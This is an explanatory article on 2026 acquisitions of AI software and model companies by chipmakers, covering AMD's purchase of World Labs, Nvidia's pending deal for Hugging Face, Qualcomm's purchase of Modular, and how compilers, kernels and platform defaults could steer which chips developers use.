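# Chipmakers buying AI software and model companies in 2026: AMD's purchase of World Labs and the deals around it

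## The layers of the AI industry and why a chipmaker might buy above its own

In September 2026 the two leading designers of graphics processors for AI each agreed to buy a company that makes no chips. On 3 September Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, the main site where developers share AI models. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang (2026), announced the deal in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. On 28 September World Labs (2026), a model company that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded in 2024, announced that it would join Nvidia's challenger AMD. AMD paid about $8.2 billion in its own shares and completed the purchase on 13 November. Nvidia's purchase is still pending and is expected to close in the first half of 2027. In October the US Justice Department was asking questions about it.

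Economists call this kind of deal a vertical acquisition, in which a company buys another at a different stage of the same supply chain rather than a direct competitor. Several stages lie between a chip and a person using an AI product, and a chipmaker's reasons for buying a company depend considerably on which stage that company is at.

### The AI stack

People in the industry call these stages the AI stack. The bottom layer is the accelerator, a chip built to train or run AI models. Nvidia and AMD design accelerators called graphics processors (GPUs) and pay a contract manufacturer, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. One accelerator is too small for a large model, so the next layer is the rack system, a cabinet that joins dozens of accelerators to ordinary processors, memory, networking and cooling. AMD designs one called Helios. Dell assembles racks around Nvidia's chips and sells them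 to companies and data-centre operators.

The layer above the hardware is the programming platform, the languages, libraries and drivers through which software uses a chip. Nvidia's is CUDA and AMD's is ROCm. A platform includes a compiler, which translates a model's operations into instructions for a particular chip. Chipmakers mostly give their platforms away and earn the money back on the hardware. Modular, a start-up that the phone-chip company Qualcomm bought in the summer of 2026, sells a compiler and related tools that work with chips from several makers. The next layer is the cluster scheduler, which decides when each job runs, and on which accelerators, in a data centre that many teams share. Slurm, a widely used scheduler, is open source. Its main developer, SchedMD, made its money from support contracts until Nvidia bought it in December 2025.

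The next layer is models. Anthropic trains the Claude models and charges customers to use them. World Labs is also in this layer, but it makes world models, which generate or predict how a three-dimensional scene looks and changes. Distribution platforms are sites where developers find, download and deploy models, and Hugging Face is by far the best known. It deals mostly in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. According to Huang, it had more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 200,000 companies. Most users pay nothing, but some companies pay for private accounts or for computing that Hugging Face arranges. The top layer is applications, such as the assistant that Harvey sells to law firms, which runs on other companies' models.

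Money mostly runs down the stack. The law firm pays Harvey and Harvey pays a model company. The model company pays a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company pays Nvidia. Some model companies skip the cloud and deal with a chipmaker directly: Anthropic and AMD have announced a partnership to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs. (The industry measures large orders by the electricity the systems draw.)

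The sums at the bottom layer are very large. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, executives reported $49 billion of revenue in one quarter from "hyperscale" customers (the biggest cloud companies). At that rate, the price of Hugging Face equals about 24 days of Nvidia's hyperscale revenue. The executives expected the five largest of these customers to make capital investments of nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. A purchase that moved even a percent or two of this spending towards the buyer's chips could repay itself quickly, so it makes sense to look for the motive in chip sales at least as much as in the acquired company's earnings.

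### Why software decides which chip sells

Buyers compare accelerators on speed and price, but a chip reaches its advertised speed only with software that uses it well. A model is a long sequence of operations, most of them multiplications of large tables of numbers. Someone has to write a kernel for each operation, a small program that splits the work among thousands of arithmetic units and keeps them supplied with data. A fast kernel is tailored to one chip design, including how much fast memory sits beside each group of units and how many threads run in step, which is 32 on Nvidia's GPUs and 64 on AMD's MI300 series. Code moved from one to the other may give the right answer but run at a fraction of the speed.

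Most developers work in a framework such as PyTorch and never write a kernel themselves. The framework calls on libraries that Nvidia's engineers have tuned for years, and CUDA's lock-in comes from this dependence. A company that wants to switch to another chip has to find or write replacements for the kernels it relies on, check that its models still produce the same outputs, retrain its staff, and do without any library not yet built for the new chip.

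Much of this cost is fixed, because it depends on how much software the company has and hardly at all on how many chips it buys. Suppose, for illustration, that moving costs $20 million once and then saves $5,000 per accelerator, after adjusting for speed. The company breaks even at 4,000 accelerators. A buyer of 100,000 would save $500 million, far more than the cost of moving. A start-up that uses 200 would save only $1 million, so it would keep its current chips even if the rival chip were better value. AMD's customers fit this pattern. Its largest announced GPU agreements are with OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, which buy by the gigawatt and employ engineers who can write their own kernels.

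Analysts disagree about how long the lock-in will last. SiliconANGLE's *AI hardware competition heats up at AMD Advancing AI* (2026) reports an exchange between two of them at an AMD event in July. Bob O'Donnell pointed out that AI agents can now rewrite CUDA programs for ROCm, and that Triton, OpenAI's language for writing kernels, also makes Nvidia's advantage matter less. Sarbjeet Johal replied that nobody can match eighteen years of work in one or two: "Developers live and die by the libraries." O'Donnell probably has the stronger argument for kernels, because a machine can test a rewritten kernel for correctness and speed in minutes and try again if it fails. Johal's argument is stronger for the many less widely used, specialised libraries, and for companies that don't want to be the first to run into problems.

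The two views point chipmakers to much the same acquisitions. A company with a small share of the market wants F to fall, and can buy tools that lower it. Qualcomm (2026), announcing the Modular deal in June, advertised software that runs models on many kinds of chip "without re-writes for each accelerator". Nvidia wants the opposite, but if the cost of leaving CUDA is falling, it has reason to want another way to reach developers, and a site where 18 million of them download models is an obvious one.

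### The purchases of 2026

The 2026 deals reach almost every layer, including the chipmakers' own.

| Announced | Buyer | Target | Layer | Target makes | Price | Status, 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June | AMD | MEXT | Rack system (memory) | Software | No price given | No closing date given |
| 24 June | Qualcomm | Modular | Programming platform and compiler | Software | $3.92 billion | Closed 29 July |
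| 6 August | AMD | Taalas | Accelerator | Chips | About $2.9 billion | Closed; announced 17 November |
| 3 September | Nvidia | Hugging Face | Distribution platform | Software | $12.93 billion | Pending |
| 28 September | AMD | World Labs | Model | Models | About $8.2 billion | Closed 13 November |

Qualcomm (2026) confirmed the closing of the Modular purchase in July, and the price comes from Quartz (2026). The date for the World Labs purchase, 13 November, is three days before AMD announced it and comes from AMD's amended filing with the US securities regulator, as cited in *用时46天，AMD正式收购李飞飞创办的World Labs* (张, 2026). MEXT is the hardest company to assign to a layer. AMD (2026) describes its product as predictive technology that makes flash storage behave more like a computer's faster and more expensive working memory, so it counts here as system-layer software.

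Taalas, the exception in the table, designs chips for inference (running a trained model to produce outputs). AMD (2026) announced its agreement to buy Taalas in August. The price includes up to about $1.4 billion that AMD owes only if Taalas meets certain conditions, according to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026).

The three software and model purchases with known prices add up to about $25 billion, more than eight times the price of Taalas. But chipmakers are still interested in chips. In December 2025 Nvidia paid a reported $20 billion, nearly as much as the three purchases combined, to license the technology of Groq, another designer of inference chips, and hire its founder.

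### Four reasons to buy upward

A chipmaker might buy a company higher in the stack to make a complementary product cheaper or better, to learn what future chips must do, to steer demand towards its own hardware, or to hire people it could not easily get otherwise. Companies tend to give several of these reasons when they announce a deal, so announcements are poor evidence of which one mattered. A more useful approach is to ask what an outsider would later observe if a given motive had been the real one.

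Two products are complements when making one cheaper or better raises demand for the other. Accelerators and open-weight models are complements because a company that downloads a model needs hardware to run it on. An independent Hugging Face would spend on improving its service only what it could earn back itself. Nvidia would also gain from the accelerators sold as people used more models, so it should be willing to spend more. It already behaves this way. Huang reported that Nvidia had put more than 500 models and 250 datasets on the site, all open for others to use. Higher spending on the platform or lower prices after the deal closes, with the benefits equally available to people who use other chips, would suggest that Nvidia is acting on this incentive.

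This motive is stronger for buyers with a larger share of the accelerator market. Nvidia gets most of the extra chip demand that any good free model creates, while AMD would get a small part. A free World Labs model that ran equally well on all hardware would therefore mostly increase Nvidia's chip sales. If AMD wants World Labs as a complement to its chips, the models will probably run first or fastest on AMD hardware.

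AMD itself gives learning as a reason for the purchase. An accelerator takes roughly two to three years to get from early design to customers, so its designers have to guess what models will need by then: how much memory, what numerical precision, how much traffic between chips. In Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026), AMD's chief executive Lisa Su argues that the company has to "optimize compute platforms and models together", a practice usually called co-design. World Labs' researchers are to work beside AMD's engineers. Good guesses are even more valuable with Taalas, which, as 박 explains, builds information from a particular AI model directly into the chip's circuits. This saves time and power but ties the chip to that model.

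AMD could already learn from World Labs without owning it, because World Labs was tuning its training and inference on AMD's GPUs under a partnership that began in 2025. Large customers also tell chipmakers a lot about what they want, but some of them, such as Google and Amazon, design their own accelerators and have reason to hold back. A feature in an AMD chip that engineers could trace to World Labs' research, or a published change of plan that followed from that research, would be evidence that AMD bought the company to learn from it. Neither is likely to appear before about 2028 because chips take so long to develop.

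A chipmaker can steer demand by buying a company that may then use more of its chips, or one whose product may influence which chips thousands of other companies use. The second is far more valuable, but it also worries competition authorities more because it can become foreclosure, which means using control of one layer to deny rivals in another layer access or give them worse access. Huang promised that Nvidia computing "will not be required" on Hugging Face and that the site would keep supporting other accelerators. Nvidia could keep that promise and still influence many users' choices through the site's default settings. Signs of this would include which hardware the site offers first when a user deploys a model, and how soon after release popular new models work properly on AMD's chips compared with Nvidia's.

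Steering demand looks like a weak explanation for the World Labs purchase. AMD had already invested in the company, as AMD's *Investing in World Labs* (2026) records, and it did not need to buy a small laboratory to gain another customer because it has a much more direct way to win orders. OpenAI and Meta each hold a warrant that gives them the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent apiece. The warrants vest, or become usable, in stages as the two companies buy AMD's GPUs. Full vesting depends on purchases of six gigawatts and on conditions that include AMD's share price. Together, the warrants could add about 19.3% to AMD's share count, by the calculation in EconoTimes' *AMD Shares Extend Losses After Resale Filing* (2026). AMD paid about 15 million shares, or 0.9%, for World Labs.

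A chipmaker may also buy a company for its people. Few researchers can train a frontier model or write a good compiler, and an acquisition brings in a whole team at once, usually on terms that reward them for staying. Bloomberg Law's *Qualcomm Is Said to Near Deal for AI Software Firm Modular* (2026) describes chipmakers of all sizes as looking for technology and talent. This motive is easier to spot than the others. Its signs are money set aside for employees, senior posts for founders, a price well above what investors had recently paid, and products that decline after the sale.

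Modular shows three of the four. A news report, *Qualcomm Buys Buzzy Chip Startup Modular for Nearly $4 Billion*, attributes $300 million of the price to employees and notes that investors had valued the company at $1.6 billion nine months earlier, well under half of what Qualcomm paid. Modular's co-founder Chris Lattner became an executive vice president at Qualcomm. Li took the same rank at AMD, where she is also chief scientist and reports to Su. The products do not fit the pattern so far. Qualcomm has committed to continuing Modular's programming language Mojo, its MAX software and its cloud service, with more investment than before, and World Labs published new work on its Atlas model in November, while its sale to AMD was pending.

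## Buying the tools that run models on chips: from Nod.ai to Qualcomm's purchase of Modular

Chipmakers had been buying AI software companies for about three years before the large deals of 2026. The early targets were much smaller, and most made tools for the software layer just above the hardware. Some made compilers, which affect how fast an accelerator runs a model, and others made schedulers, which affect how much of the time the accelerator is in use.

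### AMD's and Nvidia's earlier purchases

AMD agreed to buy Nod.ai, a California start-up, in October 2023 for an undisclosed price. Nod.ai's SHARK software compiled trained models for several makers' chips. Its engineers were also major contributors to two open-source projects: IREE, a compiler that began at Google, and Torch-MLIR, which translates PyTorch models into a form that compilers like IREE can read. AMD's GPUs had competitive specifications, but its software lagged well behind CUDA, and few engineers knew how to build compilers for AI. Nod.ai's founder, Anush Elangovan, went on to lead AMD's AI software work, including ROCm. AMD was mostly buying the engineers' time, since IREE and Torch-MLIR are still open source and anyone, including Nvidia, can use the code they wrote.

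Before World Labs, AMD had already bought a model laboratory, Silo AI in Helsinki, which had about 300 staff. AMD paid $665 million in cash for it in August 2024, about a twelfth of the price of World Labs. Silo AI trained Poro and Viking, open-weight language models for Finnish and other Nordic languages, on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that uses AMD GPUs. It earned its money by building AI systems for large companies. Now called AMD Silo AI, it released a second version of Poro in 2025 and helps customers run their models on AMD's chips. Its staff had trained large models on AMD hardware when few others had, so they presumably knew better than most where ROCm fell short.

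Nvidia needed compilers less and bought schedulers instead. In April 2024 it agreed to pay a reported $700 million for Run:ai, an Israeli company, and completed the purchase that December. Run:ai's software pools a company's accelerators, assigns them to jobs as needed, and can split one GPU among several small jobs. SchedMD's Slurm does similar work for supercomputers. Users queue jobs and specify the hardware each one needs, and Slurm starts the jobs as machines become free.

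Helping customers get by with fewer chips may not hurt Nvidia's sales much. If 1,000 accelerators are busy 40% of the time and a better scheduler raises this to 80%, the owner gets the output of another 1,000 without buying them. But each accelerator now does twice as much for the same money, so some projects that could not justify the hardware before can do so now. And while customers want more chips than Nvidia can supply, it loses few sales.

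Of the two schedulers, Slurm mattered more to Nvidia's rivals. Run:ai supported only Nvidia's GPUs when Nvidia bought it, so the rivals had little to lose. Nvidia now sells the full product as NVIDIA Run:ai and released its scheduling core as open source in 2025. Slurm runs on nearly everyone's hardware. It finds the accelerators in a server through a separate plug-in for each maker, and somebody has to keep AMD's plug-in working when AMD changes its chips. Nvidia promised to keep Slurm open source and vendor-neutral. Slurm's licence would let others continue the code without Nvidia, although many of the people who know it best now work there. Competition authorities asked questions about both purchases.

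### What Qualcomm paid for Modular

Qualcomm made phone chips before it moved into AI data centres, and its phone business is shrinking. In the quarter that ended in June 2026, its revenue from handset chips fell by a fifth, to $5.1 billion. The company announced the Modular deal on 24 June, shortly before an investor event in New York. According to SiliconANGLE's *Qualcomm shares jump 14% on Modular acquisition, guidance upgrade* (2026), it also previewed two AI chips and told investors to expect $40 billion in non-handset revenue in fiscal 2029.

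A company with new accelerators and few existing users has a software problem each time it launches a chip. One reason Qualcomm gave for buying Modular was "day-zero performance", meaning that models should run fast on a new chip from its launch. Reuters' *Qualcomm to buy startup Modular for $4 billion in AI software push* (2026) presents the deal more broadly, as a challenge to CUDA.

Qualcomm agreed to pay for Modular entirely in its own shares, up to a maximum of 19.2 million. At the last closing price before the news, these were worth $3.92 billion, or about $204 each. The share price then fell. In its quarterly filing, Qualcomm (2026) says the deal closed on 28 July, a day before the announcement, and values it at about $3.1 billion. It issued 18 million shares, which works out at roughly $172 each. The widely repeated figure of nearly $4 billion is therefore about a quarter more than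 Modular's owners received.

The premium over Modular's previous valuation also looks smaller at the closing price. Press reports put the September 2025 valuation at $1.6 billion, while ABI Research puts it at $1.9 billion. Qualcomm paid between 1.6 and 1.9 times that valuation, rather than the 2.5 times that the June price suggested.

The filing is further evidence that Qualcomm was paying for people. Executives received 4 million of the 18 million shares, or about $700 million in stock, on condition that they stay for four years. Qualcomm had used a similar arrangement in late 2025, when it bought the connectivity company Alphawave for $2.3 billion. Modular's co-founder Tim Davis stayed to run it as a unit of Qualcomm, while Lattner took charge of AI software across Qualcomm.

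### How one program reaches two chips

Lattner had long worked on this problem. He started LLVM, a widely used open-source toolkit for building compilers, and later, at Google, led the creation of MLIR, a related toolkit that IREE also uses. Modular, which he and Davis founded in 2022, builds on both. Dakkak (2026), Modular's chief scientist, describes three layered products in *The Modular Platform*. Mojo is a programming language that resembles Python but gives programmers close control of the hardware. MAX contains model definitions, kernels and the software that handles users' requests. Modular Cloud runs both as a paid service.

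A matrix multiplication shows how they fit together. In one layer of a language model, a table A describes the text being processed and a table B holds trained weights. Each entry of the result C is a sum of products:

Cᵢⱼ = Σₖ AᵢₖBₖⱼ

The number of rows in A, usually called M, is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes at once. M is 1 when the model writes a reply to a single user, one token at a time, and can be in the thousands when the model reads a long prompt.

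A developer first uses MAX to describe the layer in Python as a multiplication, without specifying a chip. MAX's graph compiler then turns the whole model into a network of operations and merges neighbouring ones where it can, so that the chip does not have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back. Next, it matches each operation to a kernel written in Mojo.

For simple operations, such as adding two lists of numbers, Modular's programmers describe the calculation separately from how a chip should loop through it, so much of the code can be reused. Matrix multiplication takes up so much of a model's running time that engineers write separate versions for particular kinds of chip, and conditions in the source code determine which version the compiler includes.

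On an Nvidia GPU, the kernel divides the result C into tiles and assigns each tile to a block of threads. The threads copy the matching strips of A and B into fast memory near the arithmetic units, and circuits called tensor cores multiply them. The GPU keeps many groups of 32 threads ready so one group can work while another waits for data. The Mojo compiler uses LLVM to produce PTX, an intermediate code defined by Nvidia, and Nvidia's software turns PTX into instructions for the chip. So a program that avoids CUDA's language and libraries still needs Nvidia's software for the last step.

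The route to Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 Ultra is quite different. *Modular and Qualcomm* (Reyes, Handa and colleagues, 2026), an account by engineers who did the work, describes a card with four chips, each with 16 cores and 32 GB of memory. The kernel divides the multiplication among cores and their threads instead of among tiles and blocks. It must also explicitly request each transfer from main memory into the fast on-chip memory, because it cannot rely on a cache to hide the delay. Mojo's compiler produces the final instructions using LLVM's existing component for Qualcomm's Hexagon processor design.

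Each core has two units that could do the arithmetic. The vector unit applies one instruction to a long row of numbers. The matrix unit multiplies whole blocks and is much faster on large jobs, but it accepts data only in a special arrangement, and rearranging the data takes time. The better unit depends on M. If each weight occupies two bytes, the chip does M multiplications and M additions for every two bytes it reads, or M operations per byte. At M = 1 the chip spends most of its time fetching weights, so a faster multiplier would hardly help and the rearranging would be wasted. Reyes and colleagues therefore use the vector unit for M = 1 and the matrix unit for larger batches.

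The same reasoning explains their later gain from speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them together. With three guesses, M for the large model rises from 1 to 4, which was enough to make the matrix unit worth using.

At run time, a Modular component called DeviceContext copies the data to the chip and starts the kernel. The engineers kept its basic design but had to adapt it because Qualcomm's interface took only one queue of work, while GPUs accept several at once. They also had to split models that were too big for one chip. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B needs about 60 GB for its weights, so they divided its weight tables among the card's four chips and added a step in which the chips combine their partial results.

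Reyes and colleagues say developers do not have to rewrite any of their software for a new accelerator. That is fair for a customer whose model Modular already supports, but Modular's own engineers had to write new multiplication and attention kernels and spent months working with Qualcomm's staff. The post gives two durations for the Gemma 4 work, under six months and under a quarter.

So a portable compiler shifts much of the cost of moving to another chip from each customer to the compiler's maker, who can do the work once for everybody. This helps small customers most. The start-up in the earlier illustration could not justify a $20 million move to save $1 million, but the move might well cost it less than $1 million if someone else has already written and tested the kernels. OpenAI or Meta would gain much less because they have their own kernel engineers.

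### How fast the results are

Most of the published speed comparisons come from Modular. In 2025 it reported that MAX on AMD's MI355X could outperform vLLM, a popular open-source inference program, on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, though it described the AMD results as early. The comparison changes both the chip and the software, so it can't show that AMD's chip is faster. It does suggest that another maker's chip can compete with Nvidia's if it has good software, which would appeal to a chipmaker in Qualcomm's position.

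The figures for Qualcomm's own accelerator come from the joint team of Modular and Qualcomm engineers. They first compared MAX with an existing PyTorch version of GPT-2, a very small language model from 2019, on the same hardware. MAX was initially 1.6 times slower, but after about three weeks of tuning it ran at 6.7 times the speed of the PyTorch version. Much of the gain came from merging operations and reducing the overhead of starting each one, which matters a lot for a model that small. On Gemma 4, a far more realistic test, they report performance "on par" with Qualcomm's existing software.

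That second result is more useful for judging the purchase. Qualcomm already had software that ran Gemma 4 about as well on this chip, but the purchase gave it a faster way to add the next model. Once the main Gemma 4 model worked, the team needed only a couple of days each to enable and tune speculative decoding and another version of Gemma.

Modular's *ModCon 2026* (2026), a summary of the company's August conference, reports a more than tenfold saving in the engineering effort needed to support a new kind of chip, but doesn't explain how Modular measured it. In the one somewhat independent case, a few engineers at HTEC, an outside firm, added support for Google's TPU in a few months, with Modular's staff assisting.

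### A tool for every chip, owned by one chipmaker

Developers have a reason to adopt Modular's software only if it works well on chips from many makers, and Qualcomm, one of those makers, now owns it. In a thread about the deal on Modular's forum, one user wrote that fears of a "rug-pull" were common on other sites, and that "Qualcomm is not a partner - Qualcomm is set to own Modular". The user also expressed trust in Lattner.

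Qualcomm seems unlikely to drop Modular's support for Nvidia or AMD outright. It sells few data-centre accelerators, so hardly anyone would adopt a tool that worked only on them. Developers who use Modular on Nvidia's GPUs are also potential customers whom Qualcomm could not otherwise reach cheaply, so it has good reason to keep them happy for now. That reason would weaken if Qualcomm's chips became popular.

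Delay is the more plausible risk. Modular's engineers could tune every new model for Qualcomm's chips first and for AMD's some months later, without breaking any promise. Secrecy is also a problem. Reyes and colleagues credit part of their progress to regular technical sessions in which Qualcomm's staff shared details of the hardware. To have Modular's software ready at launch, AMD would have to share similar details about an unreleased chip with a competitor's subsidiary.

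The first part of Modular's answer is a promise, made in August, to keep supporting and optimising for other makers' chips, "including hardware that competes directly with Qualcomm Technologies' platforms". Its forum post on the closing of the Qualcomm deal also describes an ecosystem "open to all hardware makers".

The second part, the licence, matters more than the promise. On 18 August Modular released the whole Mojo compiler under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone change the code and use it in their own products. It also removed restrictions on which devices people could use with MAX. Modular's *MAX is now source available and open to everyone* records that the company later published the source of MAX's remaining core components, including the graph compiler and the code for individual kinds of hardware. "Source available" is a weaker term than "open source" because people can read and modify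 the code, but the owner may still set conditions on its use.

If Qualcomm stopped supporting a rival's chips, that rival could now take a copy of Mojo and maintain it. It would still need compiler engineers, and Qualcomm employs the ones who know the code. The opening of Mojo is weak evidence of Qualcomm's intentions because, as ABI Research points out, Modular had planned it before the deal. The change to the MAX licence is better evidence, since Modular announced it three weeks after the deal closed.

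The record since July is short but fairly good. Modular's August release notes include faster image generation on AMD's MI355, support for a model that AMD had prepared for its own GPUs, and a 41% to 81% speed-up for one family of Nvidia's models on an Apple chip. Modular also announced support for Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU, though as of August neither was in production on its cloud. At a Qualcomm event in September, Lattner presented a stack that covered six major hardware makers, according to *퀄컴, 모듈러로 AI SW 통합…스냅드래곤까지 확대* (안, 2026). Qualcomm has begun extending the software to its Snapdragon chips for PCs and other devices, and that work will compete for the same engineers' time.

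AMD took part in Modular's August conference. The analyst firm NAND Research's *Modular ModCon 2026* (2026) treats this as a sign that a direct competitor is willing to build on Qualcomm's software, but adds that other chipmakers have not yet had time to test its neutrality. Appearing on stage is a small commitment for AMD, which has ROCm to fall back on. The next generation of accelerators will be a better test, because outsiders can then compare how soon MAX runs well on AMD's and Nvidia's new chips and on Qualcomm's Dragonfly series. Modular's engineers already had GPT-2 running on the first Dragonfly chip in August.

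Customers who distrust Qualcomm have other options. OpenAI's Triton is already part of PyTorch and has far more users than Mojo, and an industry consortium maintains oneAPI, another set of tools for programming different makers' chips. A newer option is to have an AI model write the kernels. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic used the model to get one model's prompt processing running on AMD's MI355X in about three days, with Claude writing almost all the kernels. Such work had previously taken up to 12 months. Prompt processing is only part of inference, and Anthropic has more expertise than most companies, but the saving is still much larger than Modular advertises.

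If kernels become that cheap to produce, Qualcomm may have paid a high price for a skill that is becoming less rare. Modular would keep some value, because a company also needs a compiler, model definitions, tests and serving software, and Modular's own engineers already use AI agents to tune kernels within that framework. Customers would also have less reason to worry about Qualcomm owning Modular. If support for AMD's chips slipped, a customer could have an agent write the missing kernels in Mojo without waiting for Qualcomm.

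## Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face and what control of a model platform allows

Modular's software becomes useful once a developer has chosen a model. Many developers choose one on Hugging Face, which Nvidia has agreed to buy for about four times what Qualcomm paid for Modular.

### The price

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, founded the company in 2016 with Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf. In the summer of 2026 he went to Huang looking for more resources, and the two agreed terms within weeks, as they recalled on the day of the announcement in CNBC's *Nvidia Founder & CEO Jensen Huang and Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue* (2026). Business Insider reported the talks on 24 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026), and The Information reported an agreement two days later. Nvidia confirmed the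 deal on 3 September, at a price of $12,930,300,000.

About $11.9 billion of this goes to Hugging Face's shareholders. Nvidia is setting aside up to $1 billion more in its own shares for employees who join and stay. Fox Business' *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B* takes these figures from Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator. When CNBC asked about the retention money, Delangue declined to comment, but Huang confirmed it.

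Hugging Face earns very little by comparison. Outlook Business, citing The Information, gives its annualised revenue as $150 million, and Estrada (2026) puts the price at about 86 times revenue. Without the retention awards, the multiple is still 79. In 2025 Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia that would have valued it at $7 billion. Nvidia is now paying shareholders about 1.7 times that valuation.

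Competing bids explain part of the rise. Huang told CNBC that he would have liked Hugging Face to stay independent, but that there were other bidders and "$12.9 billion is what it took to close the deal". Salesforce was reportedly one of the bidders.

He also said that cloud companies make up only half of Nvidia's business and that open models largely drive the rest. If that other half is about as big as the $49 billion a quarter that Nvidia earns from hyperscale customers, it brings in nearly $200 billion a year. A 1% increase would add about $2 billion a year, or 13 times Hugging Face's own revenue. A 3% increase would add up to the purchase price in a little over two years, before subtracting the cost of making the chips. So the deal could pay off just by making open models more popular, even if Nvidia didn't favour its own hardware. Morningstar's investor note *Nvidia* calls the deal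 financially immaterial to a company of Nvidia's size and says its value lies in Nvidia's standing among open-source developers.

But Nvidia could increase its return by favouring its own hardware, which it could do in many places on the site.

### From upload to download

Engineers at Modular and Qualcomm got Google's Gemma 4 31B model running on the Cloud AI 100 Ultra. Model builders such as Google, whose TPUs compete with Nvidia's accelerators, might worry about Nvidia owning Hugging Face.

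Google's staff first create a repository, a folder that keeps a history of every change. They upload about 60 GB of weights, a configuration file that lists the model's layers and their sizes, and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. They also write a model card, a page that describes the model, its licence and often how to run it. The site's owner decides how much free storage each builder gets, which file formats the site accepts and which hardware labels appear on the page. The owner could also discourage instructions for rival chips, though the builder would notice at once.

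Such instructions are quite valuable to rivals. *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, by noze, an Italian IT firm that builds private systems from open-weight models, gives the example of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. From the day of its release, its model card included instructions for running it on Ascend, Huawei's family of accelerators. Anyone who copies only the weights to another site loses those instructions.

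Hugging Face's search normally lists models by how much recent attention they have attracted, though developers can also sort by downloads or likes, or filter by task. An owner could give extra weight to models that run well on Nvidia's hardware, and outsiders would struggle to prove it because attention rises and falls for many reasons. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, considers this "slow tilt in discoverability" the real risk of the sale.

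Download figures suggest that ranking has less influence than this implies, at least in the short run. baeke.info (2026) summarises data from before the deal, when only one model was in both the top 25 by downloads and the top 25 by likes. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models dated from 2022, and none from 2026. One small model that converts sentences into numbers for search software had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, or about 7 million a day, but only 5,156 likes. Most of those downloads presumably come from programs that fetch the same named model every time they start on a new machine, without anyone consulting a ranking. Ranking would mainly affect which models developers try next, and so which ones they run in a few years.

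To download Gemma, a developer usually writes one line of Python that names the model. The line calls Transformers, Hugging Face's open-source library, which downloads the files from Hugging Face's site and keeps a copy. The site's address is a constant in the code, noze found, so every program uses Hugging Face unless it specifies another source. A setting called HF_ENDPOINT redirects requests to another address, such as a company's own mirror, but according to noze, nobody configures it until they need it.

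Each request also gives Hugging Face a record of which model someone wanted and when, and, if the user has logged in, which account asked for it. The request includes the version of PyTorch on the machine unless the user switches this off. AMD's builds of PyTorch often have "rocm" in the version number, so the record can show whose chips the developer is using.

Hugging Face's usage data might be the most useful thing Nvidia gets, and Nvidia could use it without changing the site. A sales team that knew which of 200,000 companies had started testing models on AMD's GPUs could offer them a discount before they placed an order. *NVIDIA’s Hugging Face Acquisition Bets on Open Weights* (2026), by the research firm Gartner, advises product managers to plan "for your pull data to be NVIDIA's asset" (a pull is a download). Outsiders could not observe such use, and Huang's announcement contains no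 promise about data.

### Running the model on three makers' chips

Once the files arrive, Transformers reads the configuration, finds the matching model definition (the code that sets out the order of operations) and fills in the weights. The definition is the same for every chip, but how well the model runs depends on the lower-level software.

A GPU with 80 GB of memory can hold all of Gemma's weights, with some space left for the text the model is processing. On an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch passes each operation to CUDA's libraries. New and faster kernels tend to appear first for Nvidia's GPUs because most people who write kernels own them. BestHub, summarising Hugging Face's spring report on its platform, describes Nvidia's hardware as the dominant target for optimisation and AMD support as expanding.

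On an AMD GPU, the developer installs the ROCm build of PyTorch and can usually leave the rest of the program alone. That build accepts "cuda" as the device name, so existing code keeps working. Optional extras, such as a fast attention kernel or a method of compressing weights, are more likely to cause trouble because they may arrive late on AMD or run slowly. Hugging Face helps through its Kernel Hub, which offers ready-made kernels for both Nvidia and AMD GPUs that Transformers can download when it needs them.

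Running a model on a Google TPU works differently. Google's compiler, XLA, translates large parts of the model into a TPU program before anything runs, and it works most smoothly with JAX, a Google framework. Transformers used to include JAX versions of many models, but Hugging Face dropped them in version 5 so that its engineers could concentrate on PyTorch. TPU users can instead load the same weights into vLLM, which has a TPU version. Hugging Face was independent when it made that choice and had an ordinary reason for it, but the change still made Transformers less useful to people with TPUs. If Nvidia had owned the company at the time, outsiders could not have told whether saving engineers' time was the real motive.

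The same problem would arise with every new chip. When AMD releases a GPU, someone has to run Transformers' tests on it, fix what fails and add kernels that suit it. Hugging Face already tests the library on AMD's GPUs. An owner that bought fewer AMD test machines, or took longer to review AMD's fixes, could put AMD's customers weeks or months behind without refusing to support AMD's chips.

AMD could respond by publishing its own version of Transformers, because the library has a permissive open-source licence, but it would have to persuade developers to install that version instead of the usual one. Large companies would be little affected, since they mostly serve models with vLLM or their own software. As with compilers, small developers are the most exposed because they use whatever works by default. A chipmaker needs these developers if it wants to widen its customer base beyond a few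 giant buyers.

### Who runs the model for those who don't

Many developers use Gemma without downloading it. They call it through Hugging Face, which passes the request to an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own machines and charges for the output. Some providers use Nvidia's GPUs, while others, such as Cerebras, use accelerators they designed themselves. Developers can name a provider; otherwise, Hugging Face picks one using its routing rule.

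Changing this rule would shift demand faster than any other way of favoring Nvidia, because paid work would move from one kind of chip to another the same day. Users would rarely notice, since the answers would look alike. The change would also be among the easiest to detect, because anyone could send a few thousand requests without naming a provider, record which company answered each, and compare the pattern with the providers' published prices and measured speeds. If slower and more expensive providers on Nvidia's hardware kept getting the requests, that would be fairly clear evidence that the rule favored Nvidia.

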